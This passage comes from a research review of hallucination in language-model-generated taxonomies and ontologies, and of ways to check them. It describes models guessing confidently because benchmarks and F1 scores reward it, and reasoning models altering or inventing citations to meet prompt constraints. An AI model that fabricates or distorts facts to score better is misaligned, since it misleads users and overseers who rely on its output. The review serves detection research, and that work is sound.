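The failing share rises quickly with depth, but at depth 4 it is calculated from fewer than half of the nodes, because the rest are unmatched. The true share outside the domain at that depth could be anywhere from 22%, if every unmatched node belongs to the domain, to 78%, if none does. The plot should therefore also show the number of unmatched nodes.

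España-Bonet, Barrón-Cedeño and Màrquez (2020), in *Tailoring and Evaluating the Wikipedia for in-Domain Comparable Corpora Extraction*, used a similar curve to decide where to stop. Their program collects frequent words from articles in the root category, then measures the share of category titles at each level that contain at least one of them. It stops when the share falls below a threshold. In a manual check, an average of 84% of the selected articles belonged to the domain. But a relevant title may contain none of the words, and the rule accepts or rejects a whole level at a time, whereas the ancestor test is applied to each node separately.

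Errors in the reference can let a node from outside the domain pass. Until June 2014, Wikipedia placed "Euthenics", the study of improving living conditions, under "Water treatment". Through that link, Tagarev and colleagues' program went from food and drink to water treatment, euthenics, personal life, leisure, sports and finally football. An ancestor test on those categories would have accepted "football" as part of food and drink. That link is gone, but Tagarev and colleagues found that similar problems remained elsewhere.

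A node can also fail even though it belongs in the domain. For example, a reference might record "Saanen" only as an instance of "goat breed", and "goat breed" as a kind of "animal breed". This is reasonable, because the Saanen is one breed among many and a breed is not itself a goat. But the path upward from "Saanen" then never reaches "goat", so the node fails even though every Saanen is a goat. Accepting "goat breed" as a second root fixes this.

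Wikidata is prone to both kinds of error. *YAGO 4.5* (2023), which describes a knowledge base built partly from Wikidata, reports problems listed by Wikidata's own community, including mixed-up levels of this kind, subclasses swapped with their superclasses, cycles, and items with no class. An item with no class always fails. A cycle makes every class in it an ancestor of all the others, so nodes pass too easily. *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia* (2021) also warns that loops and dead ends limit the use of Wikidata's classes for assigning topics to articles. YAGO avoids some of these problems by imposing its own upper levels, which may make it a safer reference for broad domains.

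The reference also has to classify things in roughly the same way as the generated hierarchy. Funk and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 sorts animals and plants by everyday categories more than scientific ones. For example, "mushroom" is a reasonable entry in a cook's hierarchy of vegetables, but it would count as an error against a biological reference that treats vegetables as plants.

The test does not work directly on a topic such as ancient Babylon. Hammurabi was a king of Babylon, not a kind of Babylon, so no chain of is-a links connects them. A checker would have to use other relations, such as place and date. Checking the founding date would exclude the Central Bank of Iraq, which place alone would admit.

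The most efficient way to repair a hierarchy is to look at the first failing node on each path, since everything below it probably left the domain at the same point. Tagarev and colleagues first gave their expert the categories that led to the most articles. The expert judged 239 of the top 250 irrelevant, and removing them cut the hierarchy from 887,523 categories to 17,542 after about an hour's work.

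## What the surveys say about causes

Much of the unevenness and drift in generated hierarchies comes from expanding branches separately and using ambiguous names, but neither explains why a model lists a goat breed that does not exist. Surveys of hallucination look for causes in a model's training data, its training process, and the way it generates answers. Huang and colleagues give the standard account, and Lamba and colleagues give a more recent one organized around the same stages. Most of the research they review concerns question answering, summarization, translation or dialogue, so the findings may not apply to taxonomies.

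### Data, training and generation

Pre-training, the first stage of training on large collections of text, gives a model most of its factual knowledge and many of the text's errors. It also leaves gaps where facts are rare, too recent or under copyright. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model attributes the inherited disease phenylketonuria to the gene for hemoglobin instead of the PAH gene. They cite studies in which accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents in the training data. Lamba and colleagues put more weight on bias. For example, models prompted in Arabic have supplied Western foods such as ravioli, and a generated taxonomy of foods could have the same bias.

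Pre-training can also make errors spread. During training, the model always continues correct text, but in use it continues its own output, so one wrong token can lead to others.

Developers then train the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of its output. If every sample question has a full answer, the model gets no examples of declining to answer. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that models learn new facts poorly at this stage and hallucinate more as they learn them. They also blame ratings that favor agreeable answers over true ones. Lamba and colleagues instead emphasize memorization, fine-tuning on narrow data and designs that favor fluency.

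Both surveys list poor use of the context as a cause of hallucination at the generation stage. Huang and colleagues add that models may lose track of instructions in long answers, while Lamba and colleagues add contradictory prompts and questions with no answer, such as the population of Atlantis.

Huang and colleagues blame hallucination on high temperatures, while Lamba and colleagues blame low temperatures and methods that always pick the most probable token, because these repeat the model's most probable answer even when it is wrong. Both can be right, depending on whether the most probable answer is correct. In the earlier example of three breed names, a low temperature made the invented name rarer because it was the least likely of the three. If the invented name had been the most likely, with a probability of 0.7, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have raised its probability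 to 0.91.

Neither survey bases its account of causes on new experiments. Lamba and colleagues shortlisted 112 articles and kept 30, dropping 58 because they could not get the full text. Their summary table cites one paper for each of ten causes, and several of their examples come from GPT-2, GPT-3 and older summarization systems. Huang and colleagues cite experiments for many causes, but their tables of examples do not name the models that produced the errors.

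*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (2025) separates errors caused by the prompt from errors caused by the model, a distinction that is easier to test. If rewording the prompt removes an error, the prompt is at least part of the cause.

### Generating and classifying

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-training would produce errors even if every training document were true. They start from the premise that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones.

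They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are plausible errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). They then prove that:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

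Here δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives the statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

Suppose there are 50 real dairy breeds and 5,000 plausible invented names. The classifier wrongly accepts 5% of the invented names and wrongly rejects 15% of the real ones, with each real name weighted by how often it occurs in the training text. Its test error rate is the average of the two, 10%. If δ is 0.02, the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 50/5,000 − 0.02 = 0.17, so at least 17% of the names the model generates are invented.

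The reasoning behind the 17% has two parts:

- **Accepted inventions.** Each has a probability above 1 in 5,000. Since they make up 5% of the 5,000 invented names, the model generates one of them more than 5% of the time.
- **Rejected names.** They make up 15% of the training text, so the model must give at least 13% of its probability to names below the threshold. The 50 real breeds can account for at most 50 ÷ 5,000, or 1%, of that. The other 12% goes to invented names.

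The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that when δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's fit to its training text, so ordinary pre-training should keep δ small. They also reproduce OpenAI measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear once

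The classification test is hardest for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, because no pattern separates the right date from the other 364. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues relate errors to the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that exactly one training example answers, divided by the total number of training examples. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all.

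With a probability of at least 99%, any training method gives:

generation error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues' informal version, "at least 20%", leaves out the corrections, which matter for small collections. With 10,000 examples, the term containing N is about 0.90, so the bound is negative and gives no information. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the example with 100 million examples.

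In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast one-off details with recurring regularities such as grammar, which need not cause errors. A taxonomy contains both. The Saanen's Wikidata number is arbitrary, while the name "dairy goat" shows that its parent is "goat". "Saanen is a dairy goat" falls in between, since a model can't derive it from the name, but many texts about milk or Swiss farming may support it.

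Some errors come from a poor model rather than a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The wrong check digits in invented SNOMED CT codes may be errors of this kind, because a fixed rule determines the digit.

### The incentive to guess

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than the zero for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target in the question. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the same guess would earn 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average.

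Scores for taxonomies can create a similar incentive. The list of ten dairy breeds with six matches had an F1 of 0.67. If the model adds another name, a match raises F1 to 0.74 and a miss lowers it to 0.63. Adding the name raises F1 on average if its chance of matching is above one in three. Recall gives an even stronger incentive, because an extra name can never lower it.

### Objections to the argument

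In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper he co-wrote, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The 2026 version adds experiments that test four leading models on 4,326 factual questions with different instructions about abstaining, according to the notes for its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*. These experiments are more relevant to guessing than to the singleton rate.

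The bounds also apply most directly to models that have only been pre-trained. People usually build taxonomies with chatbots, which have had further training and may be poorly calibrated. The bound may not constrain a model with a large δ, so the theory does not predict a particular error rate for GPT-5.5 or any other chatbot.

Another problem is the definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as whatever belongs to the distribution of training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper allows other definitions of error, including factual falsehood, but assumes that all training text is valid. According to the paper, real, imperfect data should produce more errors.

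The framework fits hierarchies only loosely. It treats a list with one invented breed and a list with twenty as equally wrong, although Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. The general bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions such as "Is the Angora a dairy goat?", because with one right answer and one wrong one, the correction term is 1, which cancels the rest of the bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

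Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio reports a proof that it is for any computable language model. The proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the model's output on infinitely many questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects inevitability because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible because the proof allows only one correct output per question, while the OpenAI paper also accepts "I don't know". However, a model that always abstained would avoid hallucination only by producing an empty taxonomy.

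### Missing facts and facts the model fails to produce

A model may make an error because it lacks a fact, or because it has the fact but does not produce it in response to a particular prompt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B the same factual questions repeatedly, with different wording, instructions and sampling settings.

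They call a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if any repetition produces the right one. If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, it is a "confabulation". If every answer is wrong but at least one expresses uncertainty, they do not count the case as a hallucination. With ten paraphrases, the wrong answers divided as follows:

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
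|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One instruction allowing "I don't know" added | 64% | 4% | 32% |

More than 60% of the errors were therefore on questions that the model could answer correctly under some condition. This standard is generous, because across 30 paraphrases the model answered a typical question in this group correctly only 13% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. Lucky guesses may also count. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right by luck, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one right answer.

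The fall in confabulations from 36% to 4% also needs careful interpretation, because a single expression of uncertainty moves a question into the last column even if the original answer was confidently wrong.

The division helped predict which errors were easier to correct. Seven uncertainty-based methods corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations.

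Changing the sampling settings affected the wording of Llama's answers more than their labels. Across the settings, all at temperature 0.7 or below, the answers were worded identically only 34% of the time, but their labels agreed 85% of the time. These results don't settle the surveys' disagreement about temperature, because Funk and colleagues sampled their hierarchies at temperature 2, above the range tested here.

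Kim and colleagues tested questions with single answers, not hierarchies. If the distinction also applies to hierarchies, rephrasing the prompt might correct a model that puts "Angora" under "dairy goats" but states elsewhere that farmers keep Angoras for mohair. It would help less with a breed the model has no information about.

### Reasoning under strict constraints

A prompt can also ask for something that hardly exists. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computing topics. Researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, so journal articles are scarce. The prompt required a structured record with every field filled in, which left the models no way to decline. Students looked up each title in Google Scholar, and Niimi checked their results.

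Each column below covers 250 records. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the request before answering. Gemini's lower setting reduced this step but did not fully disable it.

| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper with details altered to resemble a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
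| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

In one altered record, a NeurIPS conference paper appears as an article in an IEEE journal, with false issue and page numbers. This kind of error is hard to catch because a search for the title still finds the paper. The increase in invented papers was statistically significant for Gemini but not for GPT-5.2.

Niimi concludes that reasoning led the models to distort facts to satisfy the constraint. Reasoning produced more distorted records, but also many more usable ones. After subtracting the three kinds of error, about 12% of GPT-5.2's records remain as real journal articles without reasoning, and 65% with it. For Gemini, the share rises from 21% to 49%. Niimi did not examine the reasoning itself or test a prompt that allowed fewer than ten records, so it is unclear how much of the distortion an option to decline would have prevented.

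*ReLTEx* requests a fixed number of children, which may similarly lead a model to distort facts. A model that has no more dairy goat breeds to list might take real breeds from another branch and describe them as dairy goats.

### Evidence from structured output

Studies of triples, records and hierarchies support some of these causes better than others:

| Proposed cause | Closest evidence from structured output | Status for taxonomies |
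|---|---|---|
| Errors in training data | GPT-3.5 put fungi among non-flowering plants, an outdated view | Inferred, because nobody traced the error to the data |
| Rare facts | Exposure to an identifier best predicted whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave it correctly | Supported for identifiers, inferred for nodes and is-a links |
| Rewards for guessing | Models described invented subjects although the prompt allowed an empty list | Behavior shown for triples, but its cause is inferred |
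| Temperature | Funk and colleagues used a high temperature but did not compare error rates | Inferred from other kinds of text |
| Constraints in the prompt | Niimi found altered and invented bibliographic records | Shown to interact with reasoning in records, inferred for hierarchies |
| Facts learned in only one direction | GPT-4.1 gave the expected spouse for 9 of 100 reversed triples | Shown for marriages, inferred for is-a links |

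The evidence on rare facts extends to citations. Niimi cites his earlier study, in which GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word. Yet GPTKB v1.5 was about as accurate on obscure subjects, for which the prompt called for fewer facts, as on well-known ones. Rarity may therefore matter less when a model can give any facts about a subject than when it has to supply a particular identifier.

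### How much size helps

If small models hallucinate because they store or use facts poorly, larger ones should do better. Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza tested this in *When Does Bigger Help?* (2026), using 13 models on four ontologies. For each query, a search program retrieved the ten most similar concepts from the ontology, and the language model then judged possible relations. They used the same retrieval settings and prompts for every model.

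The results for is-a links are below. MFOEM is an ontology of emotions, MatWerk covers materials science and engineering, and MDS covers materials data science. Qwen model names include the number of parameters, the values a model learns, in billions (B).

| Model | MFOEM precision | MFOEM recall | MFOEM F1 | MatWerk F1 | MDS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.8% | 61.8% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 2.5% |
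| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.9% | 61.8% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.7% | 60.6% | 15.2% | 12.1% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 15.4% | 59.2% | 24.4% | 23.1% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.9% | 55.3% | 42.0% | 36.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 55.6% | 36.8% | 33.0% | 12.6% |

Larger models were mainly better at rejecting false links. The smaller Qwen models had identical recall on MFOEM, probably because they accepted nearly every candidate, so the search step limited their recall. About two thirds of the links that GPT-5.5 accepted on MFOEM were wrong according to the reference. Some of these may still be true, because the task covers only direct links. For example, "Saanen is a goat" could count as an error if the reference places "dairy goats" between the two.

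The benefit of larger models varied by task. When the models had to assign terms to classes in MatWerk, F1 rose from 36.1% at 9B to 58.1% at 27B, but the 122B model scored only 39.4%. This test had just 29 terms, so a few answers could change the scores considerably. For relations other than is-a in MDS, size made little difference. F1 was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model and 1.3% for the largest, and the best score, from GPT-5.5, was 4.1%.

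A newer version was not always better either. Qwen3.6-27B scored 36.6% on the MatWerk terms, well below Qwen3.5-27B. The study isolates the effect of model size only up to 27B parameters, because the 122B model has a different design that uses about 10 billion parameters at a time, and OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of its GPT models.

Because the candidates came from the ontologies, these tests cannot show whether larger models invent fewer concepts when they write a hierarchy from memory. Babaei Giglou and colleagues review two studies closer to that task. Fathallah and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Mistral, Llama 4 and DeepSeek all produced shallow hierarchies, regardless of model size. Teplyi and Dosyn found that larger models proposed broader sets of classes but left some of them empty, while smaller models proposed fewer classes and filled them all.

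## Checks that need no expert reference

Larger models and better prompts still leave some invented items and false links, so somebody has to check the output. People usually start with checks that are easy to run because they need only the hierarchy itself, more output from a model, or small general-purpose programs. These checks can find a node that appears in only one run, or two links that contradict each other. They are much worse at catching an error that the model makes every time.

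Suppose a model lists "Angora" under "dairy goats" in every run and describes the Angora as a breed kept for milk. The link and the description are both false, but they are consistent with each other.

### Running the generator again

A model should tend to repeat an item it has solid information about, while an item it makes up should vary from run to run. A program can therefore generate a hierarchy several times and keep only the items that recur. Funk and colleagues' frequency threshold applies the same idea to the first token of each list.

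Giordano and Razniewski measured how much recurs in their crawls with GPT-4.1-mini. For each topic, they compared the named entities from every pair of the ten runs that used the same prompt, starting entity and temperature (0):

| Topic | Exact names in common | Matches in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 33% | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 41% | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 51% | 69.0% |

The two columns use different denominators. The first is the number of names that occur in both runs divided by the number of distinct names across the two, and about a third of the distinct Babylon names matched exactly. If the runs are equally long, that is about half of each run's list. The second column is the share of each list with a counterpart in the other run, meaning a name with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. This includes exact matches, so comparing meanings adds only about 8 percentage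 points for Babylon.

In one pair of Babylon runs, 1,060 entities in the first had no exact match in the second, and only 152 of them had a match in meaning. This suggests that many of the differences are in the entities themselves, although the 0.95 threshold for a match in meaning may miss some rewordings. Giordano and Razniewski, however, conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but expressed in different ways.

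Raising the temperature to 1 barely changed these figures, so random sampling is probably not the main cause. A crawl also magnifies small differences, because a run that misses one entity misses everything reachable only through it. Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities missing from the second run and found that this was the main reason for their absence.

They then combined the runs in groups of three and kept only the entities that all three contained. Matches in meaning between these intersections rose to 75%, but each intersection held only 564 to 689 entities, compared with about 1,670 in a single run. For the published version, they used a looser rule and kept triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. If runs are independent, the two rules treat an item very differently:

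| Chance of appearing in one run | Kept if in 3 of 3 runs | Kept if in at least 3 of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 13% | 95% |
| 20% | 1% | 32% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 1% |

Both rules remove most one-off inventions, but they also remove real items that the model produces only occasionally. In the Babylon runs, 72.3% of the most popular entities had a match in meaning, compared with 48.7% of those missing from Wikidata. The Celestial Bull, a figure from Mesopotamian myth, had triples in only two of the ten runs, so even the looser rule drops it. The misplaced Angora appears in every run and passes both rules. The rise to 75% is therefore evidence of more stable output but not of greater accuracy.

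### Semantic entropy

Counting recurring names works poorly when a model can express one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, offer a general method that counts meanings instead. A program puts the same question to the model about ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. The program then calculates:

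semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in the group works about as well. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Suppose the question is what farmers keep the "Lake Thun Longhair" for, and four answers mean milk, three mean meat and three mean fiber. The entropy is 1.09. If nine mean milk and one means meat, it is 0.33, and if all ten mean milk, it is 0.

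Farquhar and colleagues tested this on trivia, science and arithmetic questions with Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording.

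For longer texts, "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" splits GPT-4's biographies into single claims, generates questions that each claim would answer, groups new answers to those questions by meaning, and measures the entropy across the groups. A hierarchy could be checked the same way, with questions about each node's parent. The grouping step would need care because a node can have several correct parents. "Dairy goat" and "Swiss breed" are both right for the Saanen, but they differ in meaning and would raise the entropy.

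Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples, while Kim and colleagues use it for questions that the model gets wrong every time. A method that detects varying errors may therefore miss consistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

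### Errors that recur in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this weakness in semantic entropy. They generated one answer to each question at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

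The low scores follow almost from the definition, since identical answers have an entropy of zero and no correct answer can score lower. As Qwen2.5 grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Errors that varied across repeated answers became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total.

More recent models show the same pattern on other tasks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of the questions in an official law school admission test. Majority voting did not change its score. On 1,037 other questions, voting corrected only 18 of its first answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning makes errors more consistent. It also cites a test in which GPT-4.1 was wrong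 on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed.

Errors can also become more consistent as they build on each other. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), Qwen3 models had about 30% lower semantic entropy on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in a series. The same may happen in a hierarchy. Once "Lake Thun Longhair" is in the prompt as a parent, the model may give quite consistent answers about its subtypes.

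A second model can help because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal state as it processed the first model's answer. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879. Anyone without access to internal states can still ask a second model whether the Angora is a dairy goat. A second model is least likely to help with errors that are widespread in both models' training texts, such as the old classification of fungi as plants.

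### Looking for contradictions

Logical checks examine whether the claims in a hierarchy can all be true together. Some need only a short program:

- **Cycles.** If "dairy goats" is under "milk breeds" and "milk breeds" is under "dairy goats", either the two mean the same thing or at least one link is wrong. The check finds the loop but not the wrong link.
- **Duplicates.** Ignoring capitals, plurals and word order would have caught Funk and colleagues' "Nigerian Dwarf" and "Dwarf Nigerian". It would also merge "goat milk" with "milk goat".

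Some generated ontologies contain cycles. *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* used OOPS!, a scanner for common modeling mistakes, and counted as many as 11 cycles in one test setting. Funk and colleagues saw none in their hierarchies. In *OntoExtend* (2026), where models extended existing ontologies, the same scanner found no new mistakes that it rates critical or important.

Detecting clashes between classes requires more information, namely which classes are disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. A reasoner, a program that derives the consequences of an ontology's rules, can then search for violations. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) uses a reasoner called HermiT for this and says it should reject, for example, "restaurant" as a subclass of "city". If an ontology declares dairy goats and fiber goats disjoint but places "Angora"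 under both, no animal can be an Angora, and the reasoner reports that the class must be empty.

A taxonomy with only is-a links never produces such a clash, because those links do not rule anything out. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026) reports a reasoner check that found some inconsistencies in definitions generated for Uberon, an ontology of anatomy, but none in those for the Disease Ontology. The Disease Ontology has very few strong constraints, so the clean result is little evidence that its definitions were right. Adding constraints makes the check stronger, but a false constraint produces false alarms. For example, declaring milk breeds and fiber breeds disjoint might be a mistake, because some farmers keep one breed for both.

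Transitivity needs no added constraints, only extra questions. GPT-3.5's answers about hospitals were:

1. Hospitals are healthcare facilities: yes.
2. Healthcare facilities are commercial buildings: yes.
3. Hospitals are commercial buildings: no.

If the first two answers are true, the third must be "yes", so the three cannot all be right unless a term changes its meaning. The first is hard to doubt. Funk and colleagues consider that the second may simply be wrong, which would remove the contradiction, but they find another explanation more interesting. From an American perspective, it is reasonable to call healthcare facilities commercial and also to deny that hospitals are primarily commercial buildings. In that case, "commercial building" has a looser meaning in the second answer than in the third, and no single correction is obviously right.

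More questions can narrow down the cause. If the model also excludes clinics and nursing homes from commercial buildings, the link above "healthcare facilities" is probably the problem. If it excludes only hospitals, the third answer is worth checking.

The check has to use the model's separate answers because Funk and colleagues' program imposes transitivity, so the finished hierarchy doesn't show any "no" that conflicts with it. Testing a node at depth d against every ancestor above its parent takes d − 1 extra questions.

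A hierarchy can pass every check on cycles and transitivity and still be wrong. If somebody swaps the names "Saanen" and "Angora" throughout a correct hierarchy, Angoras end up among the dairy goats and Saanens among the fiber goats. The pattern of links stays the same, so the swapped version passes the same checks as the correct one.

### Scores for robustness and logical adequacy

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies*, propose two scores that take the meanings of the names into account. The first measures robustness, which is how clearly a taxonomy separates different ideas and groups related ones. It starts with the closeness of two concepts in the tree:

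W(a, b) = 2 × depth of the deepest shared ancestor ÷ (depth of a + depth of b)

Counting the root as depth 1, Saanen and Toggenburg under "dairy goats" have W = 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.67. Saanen and an Angora under "fiber goats" share only the root, so W = 2 × 1 ÷ 6 = 0.33. The program also calculates S(a, b), the cosine similarity of the two concepts' descriptions. The score, called concept similarity correlation (CSC), compares the two measures over all pairs of concepts:

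CSC = Kendall's τ between S and W

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. CSC is high when concepts with similar descriptions tend to be close together in the tree.

The second score measures logical adequacy, or whether each child really is a kind of its parent. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The first text is the child's description and the second is a sentence such as "A Saanen is a type of dairy goat". The strong version of the score uses the probability that the description implies the sentence. The weak version uses 1 minus the probability that it contradicts the sentence. For a concept k links below the root:

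path score = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ)^(1/k)

The taxonomy's score, called NLIV, is the average path score over all concepts. If the link from "goats" to "dairy goats" gets 0.9 and the link from "dairy goats" to "Saanen" also gets 0.9, the path to "Saanen" scores 0.9. If a bad link from "dairy goats" to "Angora" gets 0.1, the path to "Angora" scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A bad link near the root lowers the taxonomy's score more because it is part of more paths.

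To test the scores, Wullschleger and colleagues damaged five taxonomies of food, medicine and verbs by moving between 2% and 32% of the concepts to random new parents. They then compared each score with the F1 between the damaged taxonomy and the original. CSC and the strong version of NLIV both correlated strongly with F1, and the weak version of NLIV correlated less strongly.

Random moves are easier to detect than the mistakes generators usually make. When Wullschleger and colleagues moved concepts only to nearby parents, NLIV still tracked F1 well, but CSC tracked it less closely. A separate test on a medical vocabulary measured how well the NLI model distinguished real links from random unrelated pairs. The strong version accepted only half of the real links, and 85% of the pairs it accepted were real. The weak version accepted 98% of the real links but also nearly all of the unrelated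 pairs.

These tests show that the scores fall when someone damages a good taxonomy. They do not show that a generated taxonomy with a high score is good, and Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2025), in *FoodTaxo*, provide a warning. They gave Llama 3 70B only the lowest-level concepts from two expert taxonomies and had it build the rest:

| Taxonomy | CSC | NLIV, strong | F1 against the expert version |
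|---|---|---|---|
| Food, expert | 0.043 | 0.202 | |
| Food, generated | 0.078 | 0.130 | 0.023 |
| Medicine, expert | 0.061 | 0.168 | |
| Medicine, generated | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.009 |

Both generated taxonomies scored higher on CSC than the expert ones, although they reproduced almost none of the experts' placements. Several arrangements can be valid, so the low F1 does not prove that the generated taxonomies are wrong. But when Wullschleger and colleagues inspected the output, they often found misplaced concepts that neither score captured well. For example, the model put "ingredients" under "seasonings and condiments", which classified jawbreakers, a hard candy, as a condiment. The researchers judged NLIV the better guide to quality.

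The scores are most useful for comparing alternative taxonomies of the same concepts. Wullschleger and colleagues do not expect scores to be comparable across different sets of concepts, so a single passing mark for all subjects would make little sense.

NLIV also depends on accurate descriptions. If the model describes the Angora as a breed kept for milk, the description implies that it is a dairy goat, and the false link gets a high score. Using independent descriptions would avoid this but would require an outside source.

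### Validating new nodes against the existing tree

*ReLTEx* checks each proposed child before adding it to a taxonomy. Its main validator is a classifier trained on the taxonomy's own links. The classifier takes the path from the root, the parent and the proposed child, and outputs a score from 0 to 1. The program accepts a child that scores at least 0.90.

The training data include true links and six types of false ones. For the link from "dairy goats" to "Saanen", the false versions might reverse the link, put "Saanen" under the sibling "fiber goats", or attach it directly to "goats". The other three types use a different parent at the same depth, a related parent from a nearby branch, or a random pair. The direct link to "goats" is labeled false even though every Saanen is a goat. The validator thus learns to check whether a node is where the taxonomy's designers would place it, which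 is a stricter test than whether the is-a claim is true.

In the test with 52 hidden concepts, the trained validator accepted 18 with the best prompt, an embedding-similarity filter accepted 17, and Llama 3.2 as a model judge accepted 8. This test rewards leniency, because a validator that accepted everything would score highest. The high ratings from human annotators are better evidence, but they cover only accepted suggestions, so they don't show how many errors the validator removed.

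Some errors passed the checks, including "BankTransfer" under "PaymentCard", "Gallery" under the narrower "MediaGallery", "TattooStudio" beside "TattooParlor", and the garbled "Sho Emission Trading". Such errors matter more when a program keeps expanding its own output. In full runs with Mistral 7B, the environmental taxonomy grew from 211 nodes to 4,883, and Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing web content, grew from 912 to 38,603. The human ratings cover a sample from shorter runs that did not expand new nodes.

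This method needs a sound starting taxonomy, but the taxonomy doesn't need to contain the new items. If it wrongly puts "Angora" under "dairy goats", the validator learns that link as a correct example.

### False text that resembles true text

Several of these checks use embeddings, which can miss factual errors. Marín (2026) explains in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that the usual training method gives texts similar vectors if they share vocabulary, topic and form, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both natural answers to a question about Australia's capital, so the positions of their embeddings relative to the question's don't show which is right.

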